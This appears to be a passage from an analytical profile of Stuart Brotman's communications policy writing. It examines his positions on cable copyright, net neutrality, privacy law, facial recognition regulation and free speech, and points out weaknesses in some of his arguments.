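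In July 2015 Brookings published his paper "Multistakeholder Internet governance: A pathway completed, the road ahead". NTIA was then preparing to hand over its oversight of the internet's system of names and addresses to a global community of companies, engineers, governments and civil society groups, and it did so in October 2016. Consensus was easier to reach on this than on copyright, because everyone who uses the internet needs its addresses to work, while film studios and video sites have much less reason to compromise over who pays for finding infringing copies.

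### A Council of Communications Advisers

In *US communications policymaking* (1989), Brotman argued that the executive branch lacked "a sense of mission" in communications policy. He proposed a Council of Communications Advisers in the Executive Office of the President, but outside the White House staff, to handle long-range planning, research, advocacy, mediation and coordination between departments. He made the same case in an Annenberg monograph and a law journal article that year, and in a trade magazine column called "Make NTIA an Executive Council".

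The name echoes the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created in 1946 to give presidents expert advice. Brotman saw a problem in how responsibility for communications was scattered across government. Commerce had NTIA, the State Department handled international negotiations, the Justice Department enforced antitrust law and the Pentagon needed radio frequencies. An assistant secretary at Commerce could argue with these departments but had little power to settle disputes between them. *The Future of Communications Policymaking*, a law review article that quotes Brotman on the state of American policymaking, noted that entertainment and information ranked second only to defence in their contribution to the country's trade balance.

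A good argument against the plan was that it would bring communications policy closer to the president again. The White House had a communications office from 1970 to 1978, and under Richard Nixon its director publicly attacked the television networks' news coverage and pressed public broadcasting to move away from national programming. Moving the work to Commerce put some distance between the president and the press. Brotman's council would have kept some of that distance by sitting outside the White House staff, but its members would still have served a president with a strong interest in how television covered the administration. Congress did not create the council, and NTIA stayed at Commerce.

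### Cable television and copyright

Brotman has written about cable and copyright for about forty years. The problem began with two Supreme Court decisions, in 1968 and 1974. Cable companies picked up broadcast programmes with a large antenna and sent them to paying subscribers, and the owners of those programmes wanted a share of the money. Under the copyright law of 1909, the owners had to show that the cable company was giving a public performance. The companies replied that they were only doing what a rooftop antenna does, but for a whole town. The court agreed both times. This left cable companies under the FCC's authority but owing nothing to copyright owners.

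Congress responded with section 111 of the Copyright Act of 1976, which created a compulsory licence for cable systems. Larger systems pay a percentage of their subscriber revenue, which rises with the number of distant stations they carry. Copyright owners divide the pooled fees.

The subtitle of Brotman's *Cable Television and Copyright* (1980), "Legislation and the Marketplace Model", refers to the choice NTIA was then pressing, between a price fixed by law and one that cable companies would have to negotiate. Henry Geller, Brotman's former chief, argued bluntly for a market in the 1981 article *Making Cable TV Pay*. Geller thought all television delivery systems should buy their programmes fairly, with no government favour for any competitor.

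NTIA still took this view in 1988, when it recommended phasing out the licence. Until then, it suggested, the government could reasonably require cable companies to carry all local stations as a condition of the licence. This would have brought must-carry back indirectly, just after the courts had struck it down twice, because a cable company that refused to carry the stations would have lost its cheap access to broadcast programmes.

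The 1992 law complicated matters by adding retransmission consent without repealing the compulsory licence. A cable company now needs permission from a station to use its signal, but not from the owners of the programmes in it. The U.S. Copyright Office (1992) acknowledged that new technology and changes in FCC policy had changed the market on which the 1976 agreement was based, and offered Congress several options for changing the law.

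Brotman returned to the subject in 2020 as a research fellow at George Mason University's Center for the Protection of Intellectual Property. He proposed that Congress repeal section 111 after a transition period and end must-carry for most stations, keeping it for public stations and independent commercial ones. Cable companies and broadcasters would then negotiate over the signal and the programmes together. He expected the single negotiation to save money, partly because Congress could abolish the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets the fees.

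This proposal has two problems. First, a local station does not own most of what it broadcasts. Before it could sell a cable company the right to retransmit a film or a football game, it would need to get that right from the studio or the league, so many of the negotiations would just happen earlier. Second, the board also sets royalties for music streaming and other uses, so Congress could not abolish it just by repealing the cable licence. Brotman, who was once in the pool of arbitrators for these disputes, does not discuss the board's other work.

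The article's account of the 1984 Cable Act is also doubtful. Brotman describes the act as a victory for broadcasters that mandated regulation of basic cable prices, but in practice it freed most systems from price regulation. In his 2018 interview, he had agreed that the act was deregulation and recalled that Congress acted again in 1992 after constituents complained about price rises of 20 or 30 per cent.

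He called his plan for repeal "more elegant than realistic" because neither industry wanted to disturb the existing arrangement. His smaller suggestions need little or no legislation. The FCC and the Copyright Office could hold joint inquiries, and the FCC's economists could help the Copyright Office, which has no comparable unit. The FCC's chairman could act as the official link between them. Congress could also require a joint report every two or four years.

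### Broadband and net neutrality

Brotman's opposition to regulating broadband like a telephone service grew out of a dispute about cable when he worked at NTIA. In 1974 a cabinet committee had recommended separating "content" from "conduit", so that the company running the cable would not also control the programmes. Hollywood studios later lobbied for the same separation because HBO, which was affiliated with a large cable operator, dominated pay television. Geller put Brotman in charge of the question. Brotman commissioned a four-volume study, and NTIA recommended that cable companies keep the right to own programming. He told Syndeo Institute that he had always considered cable a new category that needed its own part of the law, and that it was a mistake to treat it as a kind of telephone or television service.

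The same issue came up again in January 2014, when a court struck down most of the FCC's net neutrality rules because the agency was treating broadband companies as common carriers while classifying their service as something else. The FCC could accept weaker rules or reclassify broadband as a common carrier service. Brotman argued for restraint in *Broadband policy history reflects unusual bipartisanship*, a September opinion piece. He wrote that Democrats and Republicans had followed a consistent policy towards new communications technologies for nearly 50 years, and that it had worked. In another piece two months later, he argued that even if broadband was a necessity, this did not justify regulating it as a public utility.

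Supporters of net neutrality argue instead that the early internet developed under the kind of protection that reclassification would restore. The FCC left online services largely unregulated, but for decades it also required telephone companies to carry those services' traffic on fair terms. Internet access over telephone lines remained a common carrier service until 2005.

They also had a strong economic argument. A household usually has only one or two fast broadband providers to choose from, and a website can reach the household only through the one the household uses. That provider can charge the website for good service or slow down a competitor to its own video channels. In 2005 a small telephone company blocked internet calls, and in 2007 users discovered that Comcast was interfering with file-sharing. Opponents replied that such cases were rare, and that utility-style regulation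 could lead to price controls and discourage companies from building networks.

In February 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in June 2016, but a new Republican majority at the FCC repealed it in 2017. Brotman supported the repeal in his June 2018 interview, just after it took effect. He accepted that a company owning both content and the network that carries it might have an incentive to discriminate, but pointed out that providers had promised not to block or slow traffic and would have to tell customers how they managed their networks.

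A promise of this kind is weaker than a rule because a company can withdraw it, and disclosure is of little use to a customer with no other provider. Brotman had also spent years advising cable companies, which are among the largest broadband providers. His stronger argument was that the FCC was in "seesaw mode", with each new majority reversing the last, and that only Congress could stop it.

He was right on that point. The FCC restored the rules in April 2024, and the Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025, holding that federal law did not allow the agency to treat broadband as a common carrier service. The groups defending the rules decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. At the start of 2026, broadband was therefore a lightly regulated information service, with no federal ban on blocking or slowing traffic. Some states have their own laws, including California, whose 2018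 law survived an industry challenge.

### The Net Vitality Index and Europe's digital market

Brotman also argued for restraint by comparing countries. International rankings often measure broadband by speed, price or number of connections, and the United States tended to trail South Korea and several European countries on these measures. He had objected to measuring broadband this way since at least 2010, when he published "Broadband Reform: Jobs, Not Download Speed" and "Main Street Over Megabits".

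His alternative was the Net Vitality Index, which The Media Institute published in April 2015, two months after the FCC reclassified broadband. It compares what he calls broadband "ecosystems", which include services and devices as well as networks. It sorts countries into tiers, with the United States in the top one. That month he argued in The Hill that net vitality should be "the cornerstone of US broadband policy".

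A broad index makes sense for measuring how much a country gets out of the internet, but the result depends on which measures it includes and how it weights them. The United States is home to many of the world's largest internet companies, which raises its score on any measure of services or devices. Their success is weak evidence of whether a family in rural Tennessee can get a fast connection at a reasonable price.

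The index is also weak evidence for light regulation, because countries have built good networks in very different ways. South Korea's government planned and subsidised much of its early broadband, and Japan made its main telephone company lease lines to competitors. A high American ranking in early 2015 would fit Brotman's view that restraint had worked, but also other explanations, such as the size of the American market. The Media Institute's opposition to net neutrality rules and its corporate support are further reasons to check the choice of measures carefully.

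In May 2016 Brookings published his paper on the European Union's Digital Single Market strategy, a plan to replace differing national rules on online trade, copyright and telecommunications with common ones. The paper's subtitle describes "a conflict between government's desire for certainty and rapid marketplace innovation". Rules written for existing services can hold back new ones, but companies often want certainty too, especially when the alternative is a different set of rules in each member state. On net neutrality, for example, the EU adopted a common regulation in 2015 and has kept it, while the United States changed its rules in 2015, 2017, 2024 and 2025.

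## Writing on privacy, facial recognition and free speech

European regulation is also a starting point for *Privacy's Perfect Storm: Digital Policy for Post-Pandemic Times*, a book of essays on a common theme that came out of Brotman's Wilson Center fellowship. Miniver Press published it in August 2020, with a foreword by Newton Minow, the former head of the Annenberg Program. According to The Media Institute's *New Book by Media Institute Distinguished Fellow Offers Far-Reaching Insights* (2020), Brotman argues that a European law, a Californian law and the COVID-19 pandemic converged on privacy.

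Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for using personal data. It also applies to American companies that offer services to people in Europe. Regulators can fine a large company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in effect since 1 January 2020, gives Californians the right to find out what data larger businesses hold about them, to demand its deletion and to stop its sale.

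The pandemic then moved far more personal data online. In the Wilson Center's *Digital Privacy in the Time of COVID-19*, Brotman warned that many smaller companies had poorly protected networks and that employees working from home might be using devices with no protection. He also expected isolated people to send more sensitive information to family and friends. The book also covers health information and the use of location data to track infections.

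Brotman doubted that a single federal privacy statute would be enough. In a 2019 interview with InsideSources, he called it a misconception that a "one-size-fits-all" law could cover privacy for all time. American privacy law has mostly developed sector by sector, with separate statutes for health records and student records, and he thought moving to a general law "could be a very large leap". He also said that the technology was changing too quickly to "freeze" in legislation and that Congress was slow, citing telecommunications legislation that had taken 17 years.

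He preferred what the book calls a "multi-stakeholder digital privacy policy toolkit", which he expected to outlast any particular law or regulation. Some of the tools are financial. In an opinion piece for InsideSources, he praised the GDPR for requiring companies to consider privacy when they first design a product, but complained that it was "all sticks and no carrots". He suggested tax credits for research, limited antitrust immunity so that competitors could develop privacy technology together, and voluntary safe harbours, which reduce a company's liability if it meets a set standard. As an example of the innovation he wanted, he cited Jumbo, an iPhone app that managed people's privacy settings on Twitter, Facebook, Google search and Amazon's Alexa.

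A safe harbour is useful only if there is liability to escape, so it needs a fairly strict law behind it. An app like Jumbo is also limited, because it can change only the settings that Facebook or Google chooses to offer.

In *Digital Trust is Essential for Data Privacy Protection*, Brotman (2019) cited a survey in which only 25 per cent of American consumers believed that most companies handled sensitive data responsibly. Since nobody knew whether or when Congress would act, he wanted companies to start building trust voluntarily. At the very least, he wrote, each online company should send its customers a holiday e-card explaining the practical steps it was taking.

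His models were Finland, which ranks highly for trust in its political and legal systems, and Estonia, which put 99 per cent of its public services online. Both countries belong to the European Union, so the GDPR already protects their citizens. They show that digital trust can coexist with a comprehensive privacy law, so they fit poorly in an argument about what companies can do without one.

### The case for a comprehensive federal law

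Cameron Kerry, who led the Obama administration's work on a consumer privacy bill of rights, made a strong case for a general privacy law two years before Brotman's book. Kerry (2018) objected in *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today* that privacy protection in the United States depends on who holds the data. The health privacy statute covers the heart rate readings from his smartwatch if he shares them with his doctor, but not if he sends them to a fitness app. Most data from web searches, social media, online shopping and phone apps falls outside the sector-specific laws.

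Outside those sectors, the law relies heavily on notice and consent. A company publishes a privacy policy and the user clicks to accept it. Kerry called informed consent "a fantasy" because people cannot read all these policies, and street cameras and shop sensors collect data without people's consent. He wanted a baseline law that would make companies handle data in ways consistent with people's interests and the circumstances in which it was collected.

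Brotman gives much the same diagnosis in *Privacy's Perfect Storm*. An excerpt published under his name on the publisher's website also says that protection should not depend on who holds the data and that technology is changing faster than the law can adapt. Much of the excerpt matches Kerry's paper word for word. The publisher's page does not mention Kerry, though the book itself may credit him. Unlike Brotman, Kerry concluded from this diagnosis that Congress should pass a broad statute.

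A broad statute does not have to freeze technology in the way Brotman feared. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices in 1938, and the Federal Trade Commission now applies that ban to companies that mishandle online data. A privacy law could work similarly, setting general duties and leaving the details to the agency.

The multi-stakeholder approach also has a poor record on privacy. NTIA used it to develop standards for commercial facial recognition, but consumer and privacy groups walked out in 2015. Industry representatives would not agree that a company should get permission before using the technology to identify a stranger on the street. The Center for Digital Democracy and other advocates later dismissed the resulting recommendations as "not worthy of being described as 'best practices'". Companies had little reason to compromise because, without the threat of a law,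 they could carry on as before if negotiations failed.

However, Brotman was right in 2019 that a federal privacy law was "highly improbable" in the near future. He also thought that anything Congress did pass would not be comprehensive. The following June, Kerry, Morris and colleagues (2020) reported in *Bridging the gaps* that legislation appeared stalled despite considerable agreement between the parties. Two of the hardest questions were whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

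A federal privacy bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached the floor. As of August 2023, the United States had no overarching federal privacy statute, according to Gilman and Wagman (2024). Another attempt failed in 2024, and no comprehensive law appears to have passed by late 2026. Meanwhile, about twenty states have passed their own general privacy laws.

### Where "reasonable expectations" comes from

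When asked in 2019 what had influenced his views on privacy, Brotman mentioned a *Harvard Law Review* article from "the late 1890s" and its "famous quote about reasonable expectations". He almost certainly meant "The Right to Privacy" (1890) by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, but its famous phrase is the right "to be let alone". Warren and Brandeis were worried about newspapers and photographers, and wanted people to be able to sue private parties who intruded on them.

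The phrase about reasonable expectations comes from *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 Supreme Court case. FBI agents had recorded a man's calls about illegal bets by attaching a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. The Court held that they needed a warrant. In a concurring opinion, Justice Harlan proposed the test that courts still use, which requires that the person actually expected privacy and that society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

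Brotman could easily have conflated two things while speaking in an interview, but he also writes in the excerpt from his book that reasonable expectations have defined American privacy protection "for over 100 years". That claim does not appear in the matching sentence of Kerry's paper.

The difference matters because expectations can change. If people get used to constant tracking, a court may decide that it is no longer reasonable to expect privacy. A right to be let alone does not depend on what people expect, at least in principle.

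### A "third way" on facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares an image, such as a still from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most likely matches. In *A Third-Way Approach to Regulating Facial Recognition Systems* (2021), Brotman looked for a middle course between banning government use of the software and leaving it unregulated.

San Francisco and Boston had banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, and California had placed a three-year moratorium on its use with police body cameras. Amazon had stopped selling its system to police for a year, IBM had left the government market, and Microsoft had said it would wait for a federal law. Brotman worried that these decisions would slow the research needed to make the software more accurate for everyone.

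He preferred a law that Utah's legislature had just passed. An investigator there must submit a written request that names the specific crime and includes a "factual narrative" showing a "fair probability" that the person is connected with it. The government employee who receives the request can run the search only for a felony, a violent crime or a threat to human life, or to identify someone who is dead, incapacitated, at risk or otherwise unable to give their identity. The law also requires staff training and public notice that an agency uses the technology.

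"Fair probability" is the Supreme Court's usual description of probable cause, the standard for a search warrant. But a judge decides whether to issue a warrant, while a government employee reviews the request in the Utah procedure Brotman describes.

Brotman conceded that the law should have put comparable limits on searches of private databases, such as those built by social media companies. This is a large gap, because by 2021 Clearview AI had copied billions of photographs from websites and was selling searches of them to police departments.

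In *More biometrics laws, more tactical advice, too little about trust*, the trade publication Biometric Update welcomed the detail in his proposal but asked what redress it would give someone the police had wronged. The question is fair because Brotman's article is about when police may run a search, with little on what they may do with the result.

### Accuracy and surveillance

Brotman relied on tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that has long evaluated facial recognition. In 2019, NIST reported how often the software wrongly matched photographs of two different people. Brotman acknowledged that these errors were more common for women and African Americans, and especially for African American women. He also correctly stressed that algorithms varied widely. Many of the 189 algorithms NIST tested made such errors 10 to 100 times as often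 for some groups as for others, but a few showed almost no difference when searching a large database.

He went too far in saying that the cities with bans had "largely" rejected NIST's results. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, seven months before the report came out. Good test results also don't guarantee good police work. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a poor image of a shoplifter. Other wrongful arrests have since come to light, mostly of Black people. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone on the basis of a facial recognition match alone, a limit that none of the Utah conditions in Brotman's article imposes.

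Virginia's experience supports Brotman's case better. In 2021 the state barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically allowed it. A year later it replaced this with a law that permits some uses, but only with software that has scored at least 98 per cent in a NIST evaluation and shows little variation between demographic groups. This law is also a third way, and it uses NIST's evidence more directly than the Utah rules do.

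As an example of what a ban would prevent, Brotman said that police in New Delhi had identified 3,000 missing children out of 45,000 in four days, a figure he was still using in 2021. In the trial, in April 2018, police compared photographs of 45,000 children living in care homes with those of missing children and found nearly 3,000 matches. But that August the Delhi police told a court that the system was only about 2 per cent accurate, and in 2019 a government ministry put the figure below 1 per cent and said the software could not tell boys from girls.

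He suggested that the United States could use the same method to reunite families separated at the border. The method does not fit that problem very well, because it finds a missing child by matching an old photograph with a new one. After the border separations, officials usually had the child and had lost track of the parents.

Some arguments for a ban become stronger as the software improves. An error-free system could identify everyone at a protest, a mosque or an abortion clinic, and people who expect this may stay away. They cannot change their faces to avoid being tracked, as they could by leaving a phone at home. San Francisco's ordinance cited the danger of continuous government monitoring. First Amendment law has a precedent from 1958, when the Supreme Court protected the Alabama NAACP's membership list from the state because exposing members would discourage them from associating.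 Limiting searches to serious crimes and requiring a written request, as Utah does, would stop police from casually scanning a crowd, but the equipment and databases would still be there if a later legislature relaxed the rules.

Brotman repeated the proposal in *Third-Way Approaches to Facial Recognition Technology Regulation*, an abstract for a conference at Arizona State University's law school. Facial recognition is the form of artificial intelligence (AI) he has addressed most fully. In his 2019 interview, he also said that developers were building AI into many computer operations, and called the privacy implications "very interesting". His author pages at InsideSources and Next TV list no article explicitly about AI, though he may have written about it elsewhere.

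### *The First Amendment Lives On*

Brotman's next book, *The First Amendment Lives On* (University of Missouri Press, 2022), is about free speech. It contains eight long interviews and commemorates Hugh Hefner, the founder of *Playboy*. Brotman never met Hefner. He told *So to Speak*, a podcast from the free speech advocacy group FIRE, that he had tried to arrange a meeting through Hefner's daughter Christie, but Hefner became too ill and died in 2017.

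Brotman was interested in Hefner's collection of some 3,000 scrapbooks, which Hefner had kept since high school. Brotman had once overseen the Museum of Television & Radio's archive and thought the scrapbooks might provide material for a book. He asked Christie Hefner and the Hefner Foundation for access, and says he is the only person outside the family and staff to have seen the complete set. He learned from the scrapbooks that *Playboy* prepared for its famous interviews with heavy research, then held a wide-ranging conversation without notes. He adopted the format for his own book.

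He chose his subjects from about 150 people connected with the Hugh M. Hefner First Amendment Awards, which Christie Hefner established in 1979. Seven had been nominators, judges or winners:

- Geoffrey Stone, a law professor at the University of Chicago
- Floyd Abrams, who represented the *New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case
- Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
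- Burt Neuborne, founding legal director of the Brennan Center for Justice
- David Cole, then the ACLU's national legal director
- Lucy Dalglish, a journalism dean and former head of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press
- Bob Corn-Revere, a media lawyer

The eighth, Rick Jewell, taught a film censorship course at the University of Southern California. Hefner paid for the course and came to answer students' questions every year for about two decades.

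The Hefner Foundation supported Brotman's work and Christie Hefner wrote the foreword, according to Third Coast Review's *The First Amendment Lives On Celebrates Hugh Hefner’s Commitment to Free Speech*. The book was likely to be sympathetic to Hefner, given that support and the fact that its subjects were drawn mainly from the awards. It is more useful for what the lawyers say about the First Amendment.

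Abrams defends *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let corporations and unions spend without limit on independent political advertising, but Neuborne is much more sceptical of it. By Brotman's account, Strossen recalled working for Eugene McCarthy's 1968 presidential campaign, which Brotman described as a grassroots effort that asked people for five dollars at a time. McCarthy also relied on a few very rich donors, and he later went to court to challenge limits on contributions. His campaign therefore supports the case for allowing large donations at least as well as the case for relying on small ones.

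Strossen questions the idea that universities should stay neutral on public issues, because they inevitably take positions. That idea comes from the University of Chicago's Kalven Report of 1967, but on the podcast Brotman treated it as part of the free speech statement that Stone helped write there in 2015.

The conversations also cover flag burning, the Vietnam protests and leaks of classified documents, from the Pentagon Papers to Edward Snowden. Jewell is a little nostalgic for the old Hollywood production code because it forced film-makers to rely on hints and innuendo, which he thinks could make them more creative.

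Reviewers mostly liked the book. The Publishers Weekly review, *The First Amendment Lives On*, called Brotman "an effective interviewer" but found "little light shed" on how misinformation might affect the First Amendment in future. The Media Institute (2022) quoted the praise but not the criticism in its press release. It did disclose that Abrams and Corn-Revere sit with Brotman on its First Amendment Advisory Council. In *The Surprising Legacy of Playboy's Hugh Hefner*, Semujju (2023) recommended the book to law and journalism students. The podcast's host, Nico Perrino, also enjoyed the book, but wished Brotman had pressed Cole on why campaign finance worried him so much, given the ACLU's earlier support for *Citizens United*.

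### Newsmax and DirecTV

In early 2023, Brotman applied his views to a dispute between DirecTV and Newsmax. The satellite company had dropped the conservative news channel in January after the two failed to agree on fees. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, then asked on Newsmax whether executives really wanted to appear before his committee, whose Republican members were "all huge fans" of the channel.

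In Next TV's *House Republicans*, Brotman called the matter "a good-faith business dispute between two private companies" and said congressional "strong-arming" over programming was inconsistent with the Constitution. He said the principle should apply to politicians of every party. The issue had arisen with Democrats two years earlier, when two House members wrote to television providers asking whether they planned to keep carrying Fox News and Newsmax.

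Representative Harriet Hageman argued that DirecTV violated free speech by dropping Newsmax. She said in *Rep. Hageman to Newsmax* (Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, 2023) that the First Amendment gives Americans a right to hear other opinions as well as to speak. Courts recognise such a right against the government, but DirecTV is a private company. A media scholar in The Hill's *DirecTV dropping Newsmax* (2023) compared the dispute to the contract fights that sports channels have every few years.

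Brotman's argument has good legal support. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Comer wanted a channel carried, not suppressed, and Congress can sometimes require carriage, as the must-carry cases show. But those rules covered local stations regardless of their views, while Comer was promoting one channel that his colleagues liked. DirecTV and Newsmax settled the dispute themselves, and the channel returned on 22 March, as the National Center's *In a Win for Free Speech, DirecTV Reinstates Newsmax* (2023) reported.
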